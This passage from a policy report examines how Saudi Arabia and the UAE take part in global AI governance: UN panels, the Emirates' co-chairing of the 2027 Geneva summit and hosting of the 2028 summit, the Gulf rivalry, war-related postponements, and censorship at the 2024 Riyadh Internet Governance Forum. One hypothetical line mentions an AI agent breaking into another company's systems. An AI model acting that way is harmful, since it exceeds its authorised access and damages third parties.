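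| UN Security Council, 2022–2023 | No seat | Elected member | Call meetings, draft resolutions, preside for a month |
| UN Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024 | Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Omar Al Olama | Help write recommendations to governments |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026–2029 | Nobody | Tuka Alhanai | Help write an annual report that may not prescribe policy |
| Co-chairs of the UN Dialogue, 2026 and 2027 | No | No | Choose topics and write the summary; in 2027, broker common understandings |
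| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Adviser from SDAIA | Adviser from the prime minister's office | Comment on drafts |
| Global Partnership on AI | Member since February 2026 | Outside when Saudi Arabia joined | Take part in research and non-binding advice |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | Founder and host of the headquarters | Not a member in 2022 | Put texts to a friendly group of states |
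| G20 | Permanent member, president in 2020 | Occasional guest | Raise a subject with American and Chinese leaders when they attend |

### The UN work and the seats on the four tests

The Emirates' strongest example of shaping the UN's agenda is the proposal they made with Switzerland in 2018. Guterres acted on it, and digital cooperation stayed on the UN's programme long after both countries had stopped pushing for it. However, the proposal covered digital technology in general. Britain, not the Emirates, put AI on the Security Council's agenda, and the Council has returned to the subject since 2023.

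Neither state controls the drafting. Costa Rica and Spain wrote the 2025 resolution, and South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will broker the 2027 understandings. The most likely exception is Al-Abdulkarim's work on the UNESCO Recommendation, but confirming that would require the expert group's early drafts.

The Scientific Panel will meet the test for a lasting institution if it still has funding and readers in 2028. Both states can claim a minor part in its origin. The Digital Cooperation Organization already meets the test, having lasted six years with an office in Riyadh, though its work on AI has little to do with frontier models.

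The seats' strongest apparent benefit is access to AI companies. Al Olama and Al-Abdulkarim spent a year on a committee with senior people from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Alhanai now works with researchers from two frontier developers. None of these companies has publicly changed how it tests or releases a model because of what a Gulf member told it. Researchers and policy executives can pass on a concern to the people who make those decisions if a Gulf member raises one, but on the public record Sharaf and Al Olama have mostly talked to the UN about hate speech, inequality and the benefits of AI.

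## The Emirates as co-chair in 2027 and host in 2028 of the AI summit series

The Emirates have never chaired the UN's AI Dialogue, but they gained two roles in the AI summit series in one week in February 2026. In New Delhi, Switzerland named them as its partner for the 2027 summit in Geneva and as hosts of the 2028 summit. These summits give a Gulf state a better chance than any other meeting to shape a text that both the United States and China might endorse.

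### How a country becomes host

The series has no charter, secretariat or vote. A government that wants a summit says so early, finds the money and works with the current host, as Switzerland did. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of communications, attended the summits at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and said in Paris that Switzerland would like to host one. In June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, declared its intention to host and told two ministries to work with India, the next host, according to its *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 the Council had secured the funding and expected a final decision in New Delhi, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026).

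According to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told the leaders' plenary on 19 February that Switzerland intended to host the 2027 summit, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, later confirmed it. Parmelin also named the Emirates as the 2028 host, so the governments had presumably agreed on the order beforehand. Press reports don't mention a vote or a rival candidate.

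This procedure suits the Emirates, which can commit money quickly. But being chosen this way is weaker evidence of international trust than winning an election would be, since Abu Dhabi may have needed the agreement of only two or three governments.

### Partner, co-host or co-chair

Accounts of the Emirati role in Geneva differ. Parmelin called the Emirates "a partner for the Geneva Summit". The Abu Dhabi Media Office's report on his meeting with Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, mentioned Switzerland's "interest in partnering with the UAE". WAM announced that the Emirates would "co-chair" the summit, and the Emirati magazine Al Jundi (2026) described the two countries as "co-hosting" it.

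A partner might only comment on plans the Swiss have already made, while a co-chair would expect to share in setting the agenda and drafting. Türkiye and Australia had a known division of labour at COP31, but Switzerland and the Emirates do not seem to have published one.

Swiss officials have said little about the Emirates since February. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, describes a Swiss event under a Swiss delegate and does not mention a co-chair. The Social Science Research Council's event listing, also titled *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, lists two Swiss ministries as the organisers. Public outlines need not name every partner, but they would normally mention a co-chair with a real share of the work.

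The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that Swiss officials told an online workshop in May that the Emirates and Japan had both "expressed interest" in hosting future summits. This made even the Emirates' 2028 role sound less settled, though it may just be loose wording, since Parmelin had already named the 2028 host. On the public record, Switzerland has promised to work with the Emirates, but only the Emirates call this co-chairing.

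### From safety to impact

Each host so far has given its summit a different focus. Britain chose frontier AI safety. Seoul added ethics and inclusion, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and some policymakers told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce began there. India chose "impact", and its electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

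The companies' promises changed too. At Bletchley developers discussed safety tests with governments, while in New Delhi they agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their models and to test the models better in languages that developers have neglected. The official outcome covered neither loss of control nor threats to national security, although Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed both "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever".

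This is fairly good evidence that hosts set the agenda, because many of the same governments and companies attended throughout. But a new US administration that disliked global rules also took office in January 2025, between the Seoul and Paris summits, so safety might have received less attention under any host. India's interest in neglected languages is harder to explain that way, since Washington had no obvious reason to ask for it. A host can apparently add almost any subject it likes, while the big powers have more say over which subjects are dropped. If that is right, the Emirates could easily put catastrophic risk on the programme in 2028 but would struggle to get it into the declaration.

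### Geneva's move from law to trust

Parmelin told reporters in New Delhi that Geneva would focus on AI and international law, and he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few big powers do not control the technology, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Thomas Schneider, one of the diplomats preparing the summit, had already led the talks among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But a day after Parmelin spoke, Schneider (2026) said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that his government had not decided on a focus and that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators".

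By August the theme was "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to OFCOM, the summit's priorities are using AI for prosperity and making sure people use it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. International law does not appear in this outline, but it could return in a working session because the Swiss public consultation produced strong support for it. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) sums up 52 substantive written submissions and a roundtable of 42 people. Contributors cared most about AI infrastructure that does not depend on a few dominant suppliers, and about the effect of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights. They also wanted practical tools instead of another declaration. The partners they suggested most often included the EU, Britain, Singapore, Canada and Japan, but not the Emirates.

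The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, back-to-back with AI for Good, the ITU's annual conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. The budget is about 6 million francs, and the Swiss will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. Companies will pay part of the cost. The rules give sponsors no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

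Rösti wants governments to agree on a joint declaration in Geneva and develop it further a year later, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). The Geneva summit therefore matters more to Abu Dhabi than the title of co-chair does, because the Emirates would host the summit where governments continue work on the declaration. However, Rösti also wants as little regulation as possible and would let companies write most of their own standards.

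In October 2026, however, Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In November the Federal Council rejected a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). If the Emirates asked for a serious session on catastrophic risk in Geneva, they would have allies in the Swiss parliament, but the minister would probably be politely reluctant.

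### What the Emirates have done so far

Emirati preparations are harder to see. WAM announced the 2028 summit without a city, date or theme, and the government does not seem to have announced any of these since. Al Olama said the aims were dialogue, shared expertise and joint policies for the responsible use of AI, but these are broad enough to fit almost any programme.

Two months after the New Delhi summit, the Emirati embassy held a Swiss–Emirati AI forum in Zurich, where Al Olama spoke by video link. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Third Edition of the Swiss–Emirati AI Forum* (2026) records that he talked about the national AI strategy, investment in people and international partnerships. It mentions no ideas for the Geneva summit, although the forum would have been a convenient place to present them. The two governments may be planning the summit in private.

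Abu Dhabi can run a large event. In October 2026 one of its government departments hosted the two-day AI Everything conference, with 180 speakers and a display of AI in public services, banking and health care. Abu Dhabi wants to become the first "AI-native government" by 2027, and an official invited the world to come and examine its blueprint, according to The National's *AI safety and rapid rise of advanced technology key topics* (2026).

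Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president and head of the Advanced Technology Research Council, came closer to discussing frontier safety at the same event. According to Gulf News' *You won't be able to miss them* (2026), he called for independent benchmarks to test how secure AI systems are and said that people need to understand a model's limits before they can build effective circuit breakers for it. He used these ideas mainly to argue that countries should build their own models, though a host could also make a good summit programme out of them.

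The Emirates had a better opportunity the following month, when Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, and Guterres co-chaired a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, alongside a meeting of the UN's scientific panel. Noura Al Kaabi, an Emirati minister of state, spoke there about local languages, cultural heritage, AI lessons in schools and the Falcon models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Her roundtable was called "AI for Humanity", so these topics were to be expected, and WAM may have left out sharper remarks. Still, if the government planned to make catastrophic risk the subject of its own summit, Bridgetown would have been an ideal place to start saying so.

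### Six decisions before the 2028 summit

The Swiss have already set the theme for the 2027 summit in Geneva, but their second priority includes safe use, so the Emirates, as co-chair, could still ask for a session on AI-designed weapons or loss of control. As host in 2028, the Emirates can choose the theme freely. If they announced a year ahead that the dangers of frontier models would be a main subject, other governments would have time to prepare positions. A theme of AI in public services would make the summit a showcase for Abu Dhabi.

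Most large developers will probably accept an invitation, so whom they send matters more. Abu Dhabi would show that it wanted a serious discussion if it asked for the people who decide on testing and release and seated them with the heads of the AI safety institutes. If most of the guests were investors and regional sales managers, the summit would look more like the AI Everything trade show. The Emirates can also afford to hold the leaders' meeting that Geneva has dropped. Presidents can make promises that officials cannot, though their staff usually settle the text before they arrive.

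Most of the useful work takes place in the months before a summit. Switzerland approves outside events for its "Road to Geneva" programme. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one of them, a November 2026 conference on how middle powers depend on American and Chinese AI. The Emirates could pay for a working group on testing or on reporting dangerous incidents, let an outside scientist lead it and publish its findings before the 2028 summit. If every Emirati group dealt with skills, health care or languages, the summit would have no prepared proposal on catastrophic risk.

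The Emirates have two chances to shape the summit declarations, because Rösti wants the 2028 summit to build on Geneva's declaration. In 2027 they could propose a sentence on testing before release, and as host in 2028 they could strengthen it. It would be a bad sign if they discarded the Geneva text, or kept its paragraphs on prosperity and dropped those on safe use. Outsiders may need leaks or negotiators willing to talk to find out who proposed what.

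The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so a later summit that lost either one would look like a step back. A host that cared about catastrophic risk might approach each country months in advance and look for one danger that worries both, such as AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen. It would then defend a sentence on that danger in the declaration, even if this delayed the closing ceremony. A host that mainly wanted both signatures would delete whatever either side disliked, and both countries could attend in either case.

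The summit series has no secretariat, so nobody is responsible for regularly checking what companies have done about their earlier commitments. Participants at a workshop described by the Global Network Initiative suggested a public register that gives each commitment an owner and a deadline, with reviews between summits. Abu Dhabi could publish such a register in 2028, starting with what G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute have done about the safety commitments they signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. This would open the Emirates' own organisations to scrutiny, so it would be better evidence than a speech that the host takes the commitments seriously. Announcing new voluntary promises alongside a data centre deal would suggest that it does not.

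### A friend of both powers or a customer of one

The best argument for an Emirati host is that the Emirates have good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They deepened their AI partnership with the United States in June 2026, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China's AI efforts (Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) gives the official account). They also belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies in which China has a leading role. Few governments have good connections on both sides, and those that do are becoming more useful. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for AI governance, which could leave the two powers with fewer meetings that both attend.

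India is an encouraging precedent. It joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of its own summit, and China still endorsed the declaration. A host can therefore move closer to the United States without losing China's support, at least when the declaration commits its signatories to little. But a successful summit takes more than both countries' participation. COP28 succeeded partly because the American and Chinese envoys had settled much of the language a month earlier, and on frontier AI the Emirates would need a similar understanding between the two countries.

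The opposing argument is that a host whose data centres run on American chips will avoid any firm text that Washington dislikes. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, encouraged other countries to build their AI on American technology, according to Nolan. A government that has done so has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. Al Bannai made a similar point at AI Everything when he said that countries reliant on borrowed technology would follow those with their own. That description partly fits the Emirates, though he presumably did not have them in mind.

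This argument is convincing, but it implies only that the Emirates will avoid texts Washington opposes. If the White House wanted governments to test models for their ability to design pathogens, the same dependence would make Abu Dhabi an eager host. Soft texts also have other causes. Switzerland has far less reason to fear for its chip supply, yet Rösti still wants minimal regulation.

The American position therefore probably matters more than the choice of host. Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the Emirates will have to deal with his administration. A well-connected host could still help if Washington and Beijing were already close to agreeing on a particular danger, but it is much less likely to create that agreement.

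### What Riyadh has instead

There is no public sign that Saudi Arabia tried to host the 2027 or 2028 summit. Swiss officials named only the Emirates and Japan as interested in hosting, though their list may have been incomplete. Alghamdi attended the New Delhi summit, so the kingdom had someone there who could have asked to host.

Saudi Arabia may have preferred GAIN, which it runs alone and which opens eleven weeks after the Geneva summit closes. But only the AI summit series would give it the chance to broker a text between the United States and China. Its next chance to host is in 2029, and Japan may also want that year's summit.

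### The two summits on the four tests

The Emirates cannot claim Geneva's theme, since Swiss officials have presented it as their own. The June 2027 programme could give the first evidence of Emirati control over the agenda if it includes a subject that Emirati officials had publicly requested. A more important test will come after 2028, when another host decides whether to keep Abu Dhabi's subject.

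It is too early to judge how much control the Emirates will have over the drafting of summit declarations. The first text to examine will be Geneva's declaration, followed by the changes the Emirates make to it a year later. Nobody can know before 2028 whether the United States and China will accept a sentence on catastrophic risk, and their decision may depend on future incidents.

The Emirates have an unusually good opportunity to create a lasting institution. Swiss officials told the May workshop that they were considering how to make the series more permanent. A small secretariat could keep the records, track commitments and help the next host, and Abu Dhabi could easily afford to fund it. Abu Dhabi would have to let other governments choose the staff, or the secretariat would look like an Emirati agency. Even if the office opened at the 2028 summit, it would be 2030 before anyone knew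 whether governments were using it.

The Emirates will have plenty of contact with AI executives in 2028, as they already do through business, but there is no public sign yet that such contact has changed any developer's safety decisions.

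## Rivalry, war and rights objections as limits on both hosts

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates clearly compete for investors and for the regional offices of foreign companies, in the sense that one can have them only if the other does not. It is less obvious that they compete in this way over AI governance. Saudi Arabia does not seem to have bid against the Emirates for an AI summit, though a rival might be expected to.

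### Same role or separate fields

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have built much the same things in AI, but that on its own is weak evidence of rivalry, since plenty of countries that get on well each have a national AI strategy and a favoured AI company. Gulf International Forum's *The Strategic Costs of Saudi-Emirati Competition* lists an Emirati AI strategy in 2017, G42 in 2018 and an AI university in Abu Dhabi in 2020. The Saudi counterparts are SDAIA, the 2020 strategy and Humain. *AI Oases*, a paper on what Gulf AI ambitions mean for the United States, describes a nascent "silent" rivalry between the two countries for regional leadership in AI.

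The Saudi press also often points out when the kingdom is ahead of its neighbours. Arab News stressed that no other Arab country had hosted UNESCO's ethics forum, and Saudi Arabia was also the first Arab member of the Global Partnership on AI. In November 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Yaum, in *مؤتمرات 2026.. المملكة ترسخ مكانتها في عالم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), called the kingdom a global arena for dialogue about the future of AI. Being the first Arab country is worth mentioning only if another could have been first, and the Emirates are the most likely candidate. But the Emirates will be the first Arab host in the AI summit series in 2028, and both countries can be first in their own forums without weakening each other's claims.

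The October 2026 calendar looks more like a contest. The Future Investment Initiative (FII), Saudi Arabia's flagship investment conference, was due to open in Riyadh on 26 October, and the Dubai AI Festival opened on the same day. WAM's *DWTC announces diverse events calendar across two venues through year-end 2026* (2026) had listed the festival's dates two months before FII moved, so Dubai was not simply taking advantage of the Saudi postponement. The festival was originally planned for April, and its organisers first suggested moving it to September. Dubai's halls had more than 100 shows to fit into four months, so almost any date would have clashed with something. The overlap shows at most that nobody in Dubai minded competing with Riyadh for the same investors.

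It is unclear whether Saudi and Emirati officials attend each other's AI events. WAM's *Dubai AI Festival 2026 to unite AI governments, investors, innovators* (2026) names three government speakers, from the Indian state of Telangana, Iraqi Kurdistan and Dubai's space centre. None is Saudi, but the festival has more than 150 speakers, so three names are too few to suggest a boycott.

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have arguably divided the field, since they have put their effort into different projects. Riyadh has its UNESCO centre, the Riyadh Charter for the Islamic world and the headquarters of the Digital Cooperation Organization, while Abu Dhabi has the AI summit series. Neither state seems to have tried to take the other's place, and the Emirates even backed the Riyadh Charter.

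This division probably arose without a plan, as each country took the opportunities that suited its connections. No public agreement assigns forums to either one, and in its 2020 strategy Saudi Arabia aimed to lead the global dialogue on AI, which leaves no obvious room for an Emirati share. The Cairo Review's *The New Gulf Realignments* describes the wider relationship similarly, as two large economies pursuing increasingly autonomous strategies without trying to isolate each other.

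The evidence therefore suggests that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates compete for business and reputation, but it does not yet show them competing for particular roles in AI governance. There would be good reason to change that view if Saudi Arabia bid for an AI summit that the Emirates also wanted, or if the Emirates tried to set up their own UNESCO centre for AI ethics.

### How far the political quarrel has reached

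The two governments have quarrelled openly since December 2025, when Emirati-backed separatists advanced in Yemen and a Saudi-led coalition bombed a weapons shipment linked to the Emirates. The dispute spread to the World Defense Show in Riyadh in February 2026. About 30 Emirati companies were listed, but none attended, according to Semafor's *UAE edged out of Riyadh defense fair* (2026). The organisers turned the space reserved for EDGE, a large Abu Dhabi arms maker, into a coffee shop. Some companies based in the Emirates also reported trouble getting Saudi visas.

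There is no public sign that the quarrel has kept any exhibitor or attendee away from an AI forum. Governments can easily use arms companies to send a political message, since they own or closely supervise many of them. They could use AI companies in the same way, and a visa problem would stop an AI researcher as easily as an arms dealer. GAIN in September 2027 will be a good test, because G42 and the Emirati ministry would be natural guests.

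For now, both governments have reasons to limit their dispute. Mondaq's July 2026 analysis, *The Reality Of UAE-Saudi Tensions*, reports blocked bank transfers and delayed lorries. It still finds the two states more aligned than not, partly because the war with Iran has pushed them to present a united front. The war has disrupted their events far more than the dispute has.

### Why the Future Investment Initiative moved

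On 19 October 2026, FII's organisers postponed its tenth edition, planned for 26 to 29 October, to 2027. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement that controls part of Yemen, were attacking Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones at the time. A strike on Riyadh's international airport on 10 October killed 13 people and closed the airport, with no clear date for reopening, according to The Straits Times' *Saudi flagship investment conference pushed to 2027 after Houthi attacks*. Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia postpones 'Davos in the Desert' conference amid Houthi attacks* (2026) reports at least 18 deaths at the airport that month, which may include later strikes.

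The organisers did not mention any of this. *Saudi Arabia postpones FII conference in Riyadh after Houthi attacks* (The National, 2026) reports that they said they wanted the anniversary edition to have the scale and quality guests expected. On the same day, the German-owned organiser of Intersec Saudi Arabia, a security trade fair, also moved its event to 2027 and cited the safety of visitors and staff. FII is a state-backed event meant to attract foreign money, so its organisers had a strong reason not to tell investors that Riyadh was dangerous.

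Given the timing, security is by far the most likely reason. Earlier in October, Saudi Arabia still planned to go ahead, with online attendance and alternative routes by air and land, but executives were reluctant to come. Big banks and private-equity firms had privately told the governor of the Public Investment Fund that they were worried about safety, Khaleej Times reports, citing Semafor.

FII is an investment conference, so its postponement did not delay any rules on AI. But it seems to bring more powerful people to Riyadh than GAIN does. The 2025 guest list included about 20 heads of state and China's vice-president, and the organisers expected Humain to sign deals there with several foreign companies, according to Dawn's *Saudi Arabia hosts world’s business elite with eyes on gigaprojects, AI*. The postponement cost Saudi leaders a regular chance to talk to such people about AI, including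 its dangers if they had wanted to. A summit between the EU and the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, had been set for 24 October and also did not go ahead as planned, according to EnterpriseAM's *Future Investment Initiative gets postponed to next year* (2026).

UNESCO's forum had met in Riyadh a month earlier. If UNESCO had chosen mid-October, it would probably have had to postpone the forum or hold it online, however well the Saudi hosts had prepared.

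### Technology events in the Emirates

Iran began attacking the Emirates and other Gulf states on 28 February 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with it. The Emirati authorities closed or restricted the country's airspace and announced a full return to normal air traffic only in May, according to The National's *Dubai's Arabian Travel Market rescheduled for September after Iran war delay* (2026).

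The Dubai AI Festival, due on 6 and 7 April, was the one AI event that clearly moved because of the war. ZDNet Korea's *'중동 AI 행사' 줄줄이 보류…韓, 해외 시장 진출 '차질'* (2026) reports that officials from South Korea's science ministry and IT promotion agency did not travel, although the government had planned a Korean pavilion. TOKEN2049, a cryptocurrency conference in Dubai, was also postponed from April. Protos' *US-Israeli war with Iran forces TOKEN2049 cancellation* (2026) reports that its organisers had told Fortune four days before news of the delay broke that preparations were in full swing.

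| Event | What happened | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|
| TOKEN2049, Dubai | Moved from April 2026 to April 2027 | War and its effect on travel |
| Dubai AI Festival | Moved from 6–7 April to 26–27 October 2026 | War |
| AI Everything, Abu Dhabi | Opened on 6 October 2026 | No sign of a change |
| Dubai Future Week | First edition opened on 18 November 2026 | New event |
| GITEX Global, Dubai | Due on 7–11 December 2026 | Planned before the war |

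The organisers of GITEX, a huge technology fair, announced its December dates and move to a new venue in October 2025, four months before the war, in Zawya's *GITEX launches the world’s first and most fabulous TechCation*. They wanted visitors to come during Dubai's tourist season. The National's *Dubai gears up for busy event season with packed year-end calendar* (2026) wrongly counts GITEX among the shows that the conflict delayed.

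It is harder to tell whether any of these events shrank. In *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new targets for Dubai AI Campus* (2026), WAM reported on the opening day of the Dubai AI Festival that it had attracted more than 20,000 people from over 100 countries, with more than 150 speakers, 500 investors and 200 exhibitors. Apart from the total attendance, these figures match the expectations WAM had published six days earlier, so they look more like the organisers' plan than an actual count, though they may have turned out to be exactly right.

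The National's September report forecast that GITEX would draw 200,000 technology executives from more than 180 countries. In late November, WAM's *GITEX GLOBAL 2026 to draw 6,000 exhibitors, participants from 120 countries* (2026) put the number of countries at more than 120. Fewer people may have been coming, or the second figure may leave out ordinary visitors. The organisers treat the fair as proof that Dubai has recovered. Gulf News' *Tech, policy and investment leaders from 120-plus countries converge on GITEX GLOBAL* (2026) describes the exhibitors' presence as a "vote of confidence" in the city.

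The Emirates moved their festival by six months, while Riyadh moved its big events by about a year. The timing of the attacks may explain the difference, which does not necessarily show that the Emirates are better organisers. Iran attacked the Emirates early enough for the festival to be rescheduled within the same year, whereas the attacks on Riyadh, in a separate war, peaked in October.

### What a postponement costs

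A host that relies mainly on its reputation for reliability loses trust as well as ticket sales when it postpones an event. Mahir Julfar, an executive at the Dubai World Trade Centre, told The National that every show helps the next one by building trust in Dubai as a destination. A company that had to cancel flights and a product launch in 2026 because of a postponement may ask for a cheaper contract in 2027, book a smaller stand or insist on a fallback venue in another country.

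Going ahead under fire can also keep the most important guests away. The WPC Energy Congress took place in Riyadh in early October as scheduled, but the chief executives of ExxonMobil, TotalEnergies, Shell and BP did not come, according to EnterpriseAM. Such absences are embarrassing for a trade fair, but ordinary sales can continue. A summit on frontier AI would lose most of its purpose if the people who decide on a model's release stayed at home.

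Diplomats also depend on dates more than exhibitors do. Switzerland wants the 2028 AI summit to develop the Geneva declaration further. If an attack forced the Emirates to postpone that summit by a year, the text would remain unchanged for another year while developers released several new generations of models. The next host would also have to postpone, or two summits would take place close together, and the series has no secretariat to coordinate the dates. The Emirates could limit the damage by agreeing in advance that Geneva, which already has the venue and the diplomats, would take over in an emergency. This would be slightly humiliating for a country that promotes itself as a safe place to meet, but it would require little else from it.

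Money can make up for part of the loss. In May 2026, Dubai approved a support package of 1.5 billion dirhams (about $400 million) for business and tourism, including a suspension of hotel taxes. But governments decide mainly on security grounds whether their ministers may travel, so a tax break will not persuade them.

War might do less harm to the Gulf's AI industry than to its summits. Alexander argues in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026) that the region is still well placed to develop and use AI. He may be right, but a summit needs several hundred people to travel to the region in the same week, whereas engineers abroad can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi without going there.

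### The Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh

Some people would not have travelled to Riyadh even in peacetime. In December 2024 Saudi Arabia hosted the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's main forum for discussing internet policy. More than 9,000 people from 170 countries took part, according to Context's *HRW condemns 'censorship' at UN internet forum in Riyadh*. At the opening, Saudi Arabia called for a global agreement to govern AI by humanitarian and democratic values. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* reports that activists reacted with disbelief. They were campaigning for people whom Saudi courts had sentenced to decades in prison over social media posts.

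Rights groups objected to the choice of host well before the forum opened. More than 70 organisations appealed to Guterres against it in October 2023, according to *Online hacks and censorship taint UN Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh* (2024) by ALQST, a Saudi rights group based in London. Access Now's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2024* (2024) pointed out that activists could not be sure of taking part safely in a country where independent groups had no room to organise and criticise the government.

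The main dispute was over a workshop that ALQST ran with Human Rights Watch on 18 December about the UN's new cybercrime treaty. Lina al-Hathloul of ALQST, whose sister Loujain had been jailed in Saudi Arabia for her activism, spoke by video because she feared for her safety. The organisers left an empty seat for her in the room. She said Saudi Arabia's terrorism and cybercrime laws define offences so vaguely that the authorities can use them against peaceful critics.

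The IGF's secretariat, which the UN runs, put a recording online and deleted it the next day, along with the transcript. In January it published an edited version that left out much of what al-Hathloul had said, including her examples of jailed activists and her remark that some groups had stayed away out of fear. It also cut the names from a moment of silence for detainees. The workshop had also covered Latin American countries, but the secretariat cut only the references to Saudi Arabia, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Censors Criticism of Saudi Arabia at Internet Conference* (2025).

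Joey Shea, the Human Rights Watch researcher who moderated the workshop, nearly lost her accreditation. UN officials told her that the Saudi government had complained about a video about a jailed Saudi, Muhammad al-Ghamdi, and had asked them to revoke her badge. They referred the matter to New York and eventually let her keep the badge. Staff also took fliers about two detained women, one in Saudi Arabia and one in Angola, from Amnesty International's stand.

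The UN secretariat defended the cuts by citing the forum's code of conduct, under which speakers should discuss issues and not particular people, organisations or governments. The secretariat called the decision "non-appealable". It did not deny that the Saudi government had asked for Shea's removal, but said that it "does not act on directives from external entities, including host governments". Human Rights Watch records no public reply from the Saudi side.

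ALQST suspected Saudi interference and said that hackers had attacked two of the sessions. According to the later exchange of letters, however, the UN's own staff made the cuts to the workshop, which removed criticism of the host. In one respect this is worse than secret Saudi interference, because the UN could have responded to that by restoring the recording and protesting. Outsiders cannot tell whether the staff acted under pressure, from caution or because they honestly thought the code required the cuts. The last explanation is hard to believe because they left in the Latin American examples.

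The code would also make it almost impossible to discuss a real incident properly at an AI meeting. A speaker who followed it strictly could describe how an AI agent had broken into another company's systems, but could not name the agent's developer.

### The objections to the Emirates

Human Rights Watch reports similar censorship of journalists and activists at COP28 in Dubai. The best-known case against the Emirates is about surveillance and involves Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati blogger whose name was among those read out in Riyadh. He has been in prison since 2017. A year before his arrest, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to infect his phone with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program sold to governments, and suspected the Emirati authorities. When newspapers published wider allegations about Pegasus in 2021, the Emirati foreign ministry called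 the claims against the country categorically false and without evidence.

A flat denial is hard to check because spyware buyers do not publish their contracts. Suspicion alone harms a summit host. A safety researcher carrying notes on an unreleased model, or a diplomat with negotiating instructions, would be wise to leave their usual phone at home. Delegates take the same precaution in China and several other countries, so the risk is no reason to avoid Abu Dhabi altogether, but it makes frank conversation there a little harder.

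Protos reports that Dubai police arrested several people for filming Iranian strikes and posting the videos. A government at war has a legitimate reason to hide where missiles land, but if something went wrong during a summit, foreign journalists might not know what they could safely report.

### Whether to exclude such hosts

Defenders of Riyadh and Abu Dhabi as hosts can argue that a Gulf city may be easier to reach for people from many African and Asian countries, who often find it hard to get visas for Europe or the United States. If the UN met only in countries with a free press, it would rule out nearly every Arab capital, as well as China, which no agreement on frontier AI can do without. Governments that felt unwelcome would put more effort into forums of their own. Al-Hathloul's panel also did take place in Riyadh, before an audience that no Saudi organisation could have gathered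 there itself. Middle East Eye's headline, *Why did online footage of a 'historic' UN panel in Riyadh disappear?*, repeats a description of the panel as "historic".

The reply is that a count of countries doesn't show who is missing from each one. An official from Riyadh and a Saudi activist in exile both count as Saudi participation, but the activist could not safely attend in person. A video link lets a speaker address the room safely, but not talk informally with delegates between sessions. Critics inside the country may face worse consequences after the foreign guests leave.

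Human Rights Watch wants the UN to disqualify any host state that cannot guarantee that everyone may take part freely, which is narrower than a ban on all authoritarian hosts. This standard is reasonable, though Saudi Arabia would probably fail it today, and the Emirates might too. The argument about visas is a good reason to hold meetings outside Europe and North America, but it does not justify cutting a recording or threatening to remove a moderator, both of which the UN could have avoided while still meeting in Riyadh.

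The IGF's code does not cover the AI summit series, so the Emirates will be freer to set their own rules in 2028. They could promise in writing to publish complete recordings, and let Switzerland or another former host decide any dispute over a badge. They would also have to let speakers criticise G42 by name, though the president's brother has long chaired the company.

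## What the two states have signed and said about frontier AI safety

When the Emirates host the AI summit in 2028, they will ask other governments and companies to make promises. They and Saudi Arabia have been asked for such promises as guests since 2023, and what they agreed to is some guide to what they would want as hosts. Each summit has ended with a text and a list of the countries that endorsed it. Their signatures are therefore easy to check but harder to interpret, because a government can endorse a warning about AI simply out of politeness to the host.

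### The four summit declarations

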